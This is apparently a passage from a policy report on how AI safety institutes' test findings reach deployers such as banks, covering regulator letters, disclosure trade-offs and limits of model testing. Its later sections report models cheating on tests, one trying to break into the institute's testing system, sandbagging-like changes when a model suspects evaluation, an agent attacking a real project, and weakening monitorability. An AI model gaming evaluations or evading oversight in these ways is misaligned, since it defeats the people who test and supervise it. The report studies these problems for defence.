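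The ECB's letter contains no test results. Buch told banks to act in line with the ESRB's warning, which itself cites the ECB's letter as an example of supervisors' work. To find the evidence, a banker would have had to trace the letter to the warning, then to the ESRB's note, and finally to AISI. Within weeks, the EU's three financial authorities added their own statement, which they said built on recent work by the ESRB and others, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

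The missing conditions could affect what a bank buys. Suppose it can afford either faster patching or a team to monitor its network at night. The April test could not show whether such a team would stop Mythos, because the simulated network had none. A bank that has read only about "fully automated" attacks on complex systems may conclude that monitoring would not help, although nobody had tested it.

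Still, the simplified message did limited harm. The ECB asked banks for both faster patching and better monitoring, and it made a narrower claim about the models than the ESRB did. By December, OpenAI's models were getting past automated defences in a harder AISI test, so a bank that had dismissed the April result because the network was undefended would have been too relaxed. But our bank would need to know that the December test also had no human defenders.

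A short summary of a test can still include the test's conditions. *That Mythos moment*, a brief client note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, confirmed that Mythos was a real advance and also listed the conditions of the government test, which had no security team, no alerts and no consequences for setting off defences. The firm told its clients more about the test's limits than most of the official bodies told banks.

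The chain was also slow. The ECB's letter and the ESRB's warning came out 85 days after AISI's post, and banks' plans were due 201 days after it. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February, models would be able to complete hacking tasks more than two and a half times as long by the time the plans were due.

### Findings for the people who use a model

Institutes sometimes address users directly. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that the models were less capable than leading American ones and that attackers could hijack DeepSeek-based agents more easily. A firm choosing a model could act on this by picking another one or by limiting what a DeepSeek agent could access.

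CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test its models, because anybody can download them. Others can also check the results, which is useful because CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry. Britain's AISI has made similar comparisons, and Crisanto and colleagues cite its estimate that Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 are about eight months behind the leading American model.

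AISI ended its April post on Mythos by advising organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. It pointed them to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme for help. This advice, like most that firms received in 2026, contained nothing new, so a firm already following it learned little about what to do next.

### Four routes to a deployer

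An institute's findings can reach a deployer through publication, the deployer's industry regulator, the developer's documentation, or direct advice and joint testing.

| Route | Speed | Detail | Confidentiality | Reach to small firms | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Days at best | High on the model, none on the firm | None | Open to all, but few will read it | Anyone can check it, and nobody has to act |
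| Industry regulator | Often months | Low on the test, higher on the response | Good, if the regulator writes privately | Good in regulated industries, poor elsewhere | High, because the regulator can follow up |
| Developer's documentation | Can arrive with the model | Whatever the developer chooses or the law requires | The developer protects its secrets | Good for direct customers, poor for buyers of finished software | Moderate in the EU, where the Commission can fine |
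| Direct advice or joint testing | Weeks for each firm | Highest, since it can cover the firm's own systems | Good, by agreement | Very low | Unclear if a tested system later fails |

AISI published its post on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But its first public overview of its work came out only in December 2025, after two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The government also said that protection varied between companies and that the overview was not meant to recommend policies. A hospital choosing between two suppliers would want to know which one had weaker protection and what to do about it. Some findings, such as the exact wording that gets round a model's safeguards, are unsuitable for publication.

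A regulator can require a firm to respond to a finding and can ask a year later what the firm did. The evidence from 2026 suggests that passing findings through regulators caused delay and lost detail. A regulator could preserve much of that detail by attaching the institute's own summary to its letter. Many deployers also have no regulator that monitors how they use technology, so a small accountancy firm or online shop may use the same model as a bank and never receive a letter about it.

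Developers can reach their customers fastest. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the developers it covers to give firms that build AI systems on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. This must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, technical instructions and some information about the training data. Some freely downloadable models are exempt.

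The list does not include safety test results. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have to describe their testing to the AI Office, but not to customers. We think an institute's finding that outsiders can easily hijack a model describes a limitation that anyone building on the model needs to understand. The AI Office could say so in guidance, which would give the institutes' findings a legal route to thousands of firms.

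Even then, the information might not reach the deployer. A bank that builds its own loan-processing tool on a model is entitled to the documentation. If it buys a finished tool, the model's developer owes the documentation to the tool's maker, not the bank. APRA found that AI often reaches firms inside other software, so the second case is probably common, especially among small firms that don't build their own tools.

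Developers also choose what to emphasise in documentation that no law requires. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives figures on how often the model's awareness of being tested affected its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company for measuring this but objects that the report gives little idea whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A deployer deciding how far to trust an agent needs to know the direction and size of the effect more than its frequency.

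Joint testing gives a firm the best information, because the institute can examine the firm's own agent, with its real permissions and defences. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest encouraging operators of important financial infrastructure to help test new models before release. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England has called for more international coordination on such tests.

An institute could run joint tests with only a few firms. If each test took five specialists three weeks, an institute with 30 specialists who did nothing else could test about 90 firms a year. It would help small firms more by testing a few software products that thousands of them use. AISI has begun to release some of its evaluation software, as it announced in June, so a large bank could run similar tests itself. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes to cover the use of frontier AI, which might let smaller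 banks share the cost.

Joint testing can also blur responsibility. If an institute helps a bank test an agent and the agent later sends money to a thief, the bank may say that the government approved the agent. The institute would need to state in writing what it had tested and that the bank was responsible for deciding to use the agent.

### Whether an institute can warn a developer's customers

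Suppose AISI finds a serious weakness in a model before release, and the developer releases the model without fixing it. The developer's customers would want to know. But AISI found the weakness only because the developer gave it access, and a developer that doesn't want its customers warned can refuse access next time. Defenders of discretion argue that without access, an institute would have no findings to share.

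The reply is strong when the weakness is modest. Suppose an institute finds ten weaknesses a year in one developer's models. The developer quietly fixes nine, saving its customers £10 million with each repair, but refuses to fix the tenth. A public warning would let customers avoid £5 million of losses, but the developer might then deny the institute access for two years. Customers would miss 18 repairs, worth £180 million in total, so the warning is worth giving only if the chance of losing access is below about 3%. If a warning about the tenth weakness would instead save £90 million, the institute should give it unless that chance exceeds 50%.

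These figures overstate the harm of losing access because they are calculated as if the developer would never find the nine weaknesses on its own. They also leave out how an institute's silence affects customers' trust. Customers can take mild reassurance from that silence if they know the institute would warn them of a grave problem. If they know it never would, they learn nothing from its silence, and a developer that advertises government testing gets a benefit its customers do not share.

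An institute that loses the access a developer gave it can still test models and report what it finds. It can download open-weight models, as CAISI could with DeepSeek's. Once a closed model is on sale, the institute can buy access like any other customer, though it would start later, with the safeguards on, and under terms that may forbid some tests. The developer would lose something too, because testing by a government institute helps reassure cautious customers such as banks.

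The events of 2026 suggest that developers tolerate a fair amount of publicity. AISI publicly described how Anthropic's model had attacked a real software project, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own investigation alongside AISI's. AISI was still testing frontier models before release in the following months. But this case was easier than the imagined one. Anthropic could hardly object to an account of an accident that had affected outsiders, AISI was responsible for the test, and AISI was not telling anyone to stop buying the model.

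An institute and a developer could agree in advance on when the institute may disclose a flaw. Their access agreement could give the developer 90 days to fix it, as software makers usually get. The institute could then tell customers what to guard against without explaining how to exploit the flaw. A shorter period would make sense if customers were already using the model. If a developer refused any such clause, its customers would at least know not to put much weight on its statements that a government had tested the model.

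The EU has a more direct answer, since a developer cannot lawfully refuse the AI Office when the office uses its powers. But a developer that cooperates only because it must can answer each question narrowly and volunteer nothing. The EU will probably do best if it keeps its legal powers for developers that refuse to cooperate, and otherwise relies on the informal exchanges that have worked well for AISI.

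### What tests of a model leave out

An institute usually tests a model, but a deployer uses a system that includes the model, other software, permissions and the people who check the results. Two banks may use the same model to answer customers' emails. If one bank's agent can only draft replies and the other's can also make payments, an email with hidden instructions could cause an embarrassing draft at the first bank and a theft at the second. The institute's estimate of how often such emails work would be the same for both. Crisanto and colleagues therefore advise financial firms to assess the whole AI system, not just the model.

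The model may also change after the test, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two rounds of testing. AISI noted that abilities can jump like this without a new model release. A bank therefore needs to know which version AISI tested and which one it is using, and a bank whose AI comes built into other software may not know either.

Models sometimes cheat in tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. AISI built a monitor to catch this but warns that it may miss some cases. In one hacking test that the testers had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system.

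An AI model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Cheema reports that Anthropic's investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

A small experiment suggests how much this could matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

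Suppose the same gap held more widely, and a model suspected it was being tested in 90% of an institute's runs. If the model cheats 34% of the time when it does not suspect a test, the institute would measure a cheating rate of about 10%. A deployer that relied on the published figure would get more than three times as much cheating as it expected.

The problem is less serious for tests of what a model can do. If a model breaks into a simulated network without cheating, it has the ability, even if it suspects it is being tested. A failure is less conclusive, because the model may not have tried its hardest. A bank worried about attackers can therefore treat AISI's hacking results as a fairly reliable minimum estimate of what models can do. A bank that wants to know whether its own AI agent will stay within its instructions has more reason to doubt a good result.

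After the July accident, AISI's researchers rebuilt the test in simulation to learn why Mythos 5 had attacked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. Deployers should do the same, because their own agents could mistake a real customer for part of a simulation.

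Many deployers plan to catch such behaviour with a monitor, often a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. Such monitoring has become less dependable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this finding comes from AISI's tests of models before release, so AISI could see the change before most deployers had the models.

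Deployers have evidence that AISI lacks. A bank whose agents have handled 100,000 real requests can check its records for times the agents took forbidden shortcuts in work that did not look like a test. If it finds them in 3% of cases when the institute's tests suggested 1%, the institute needs to know. The bank may prefer to keep quiet, for the same reasons that firms hesitate to share threat intelligence, and an institute with no power over the bank can ask for the findings but cannot require the bank to share them.
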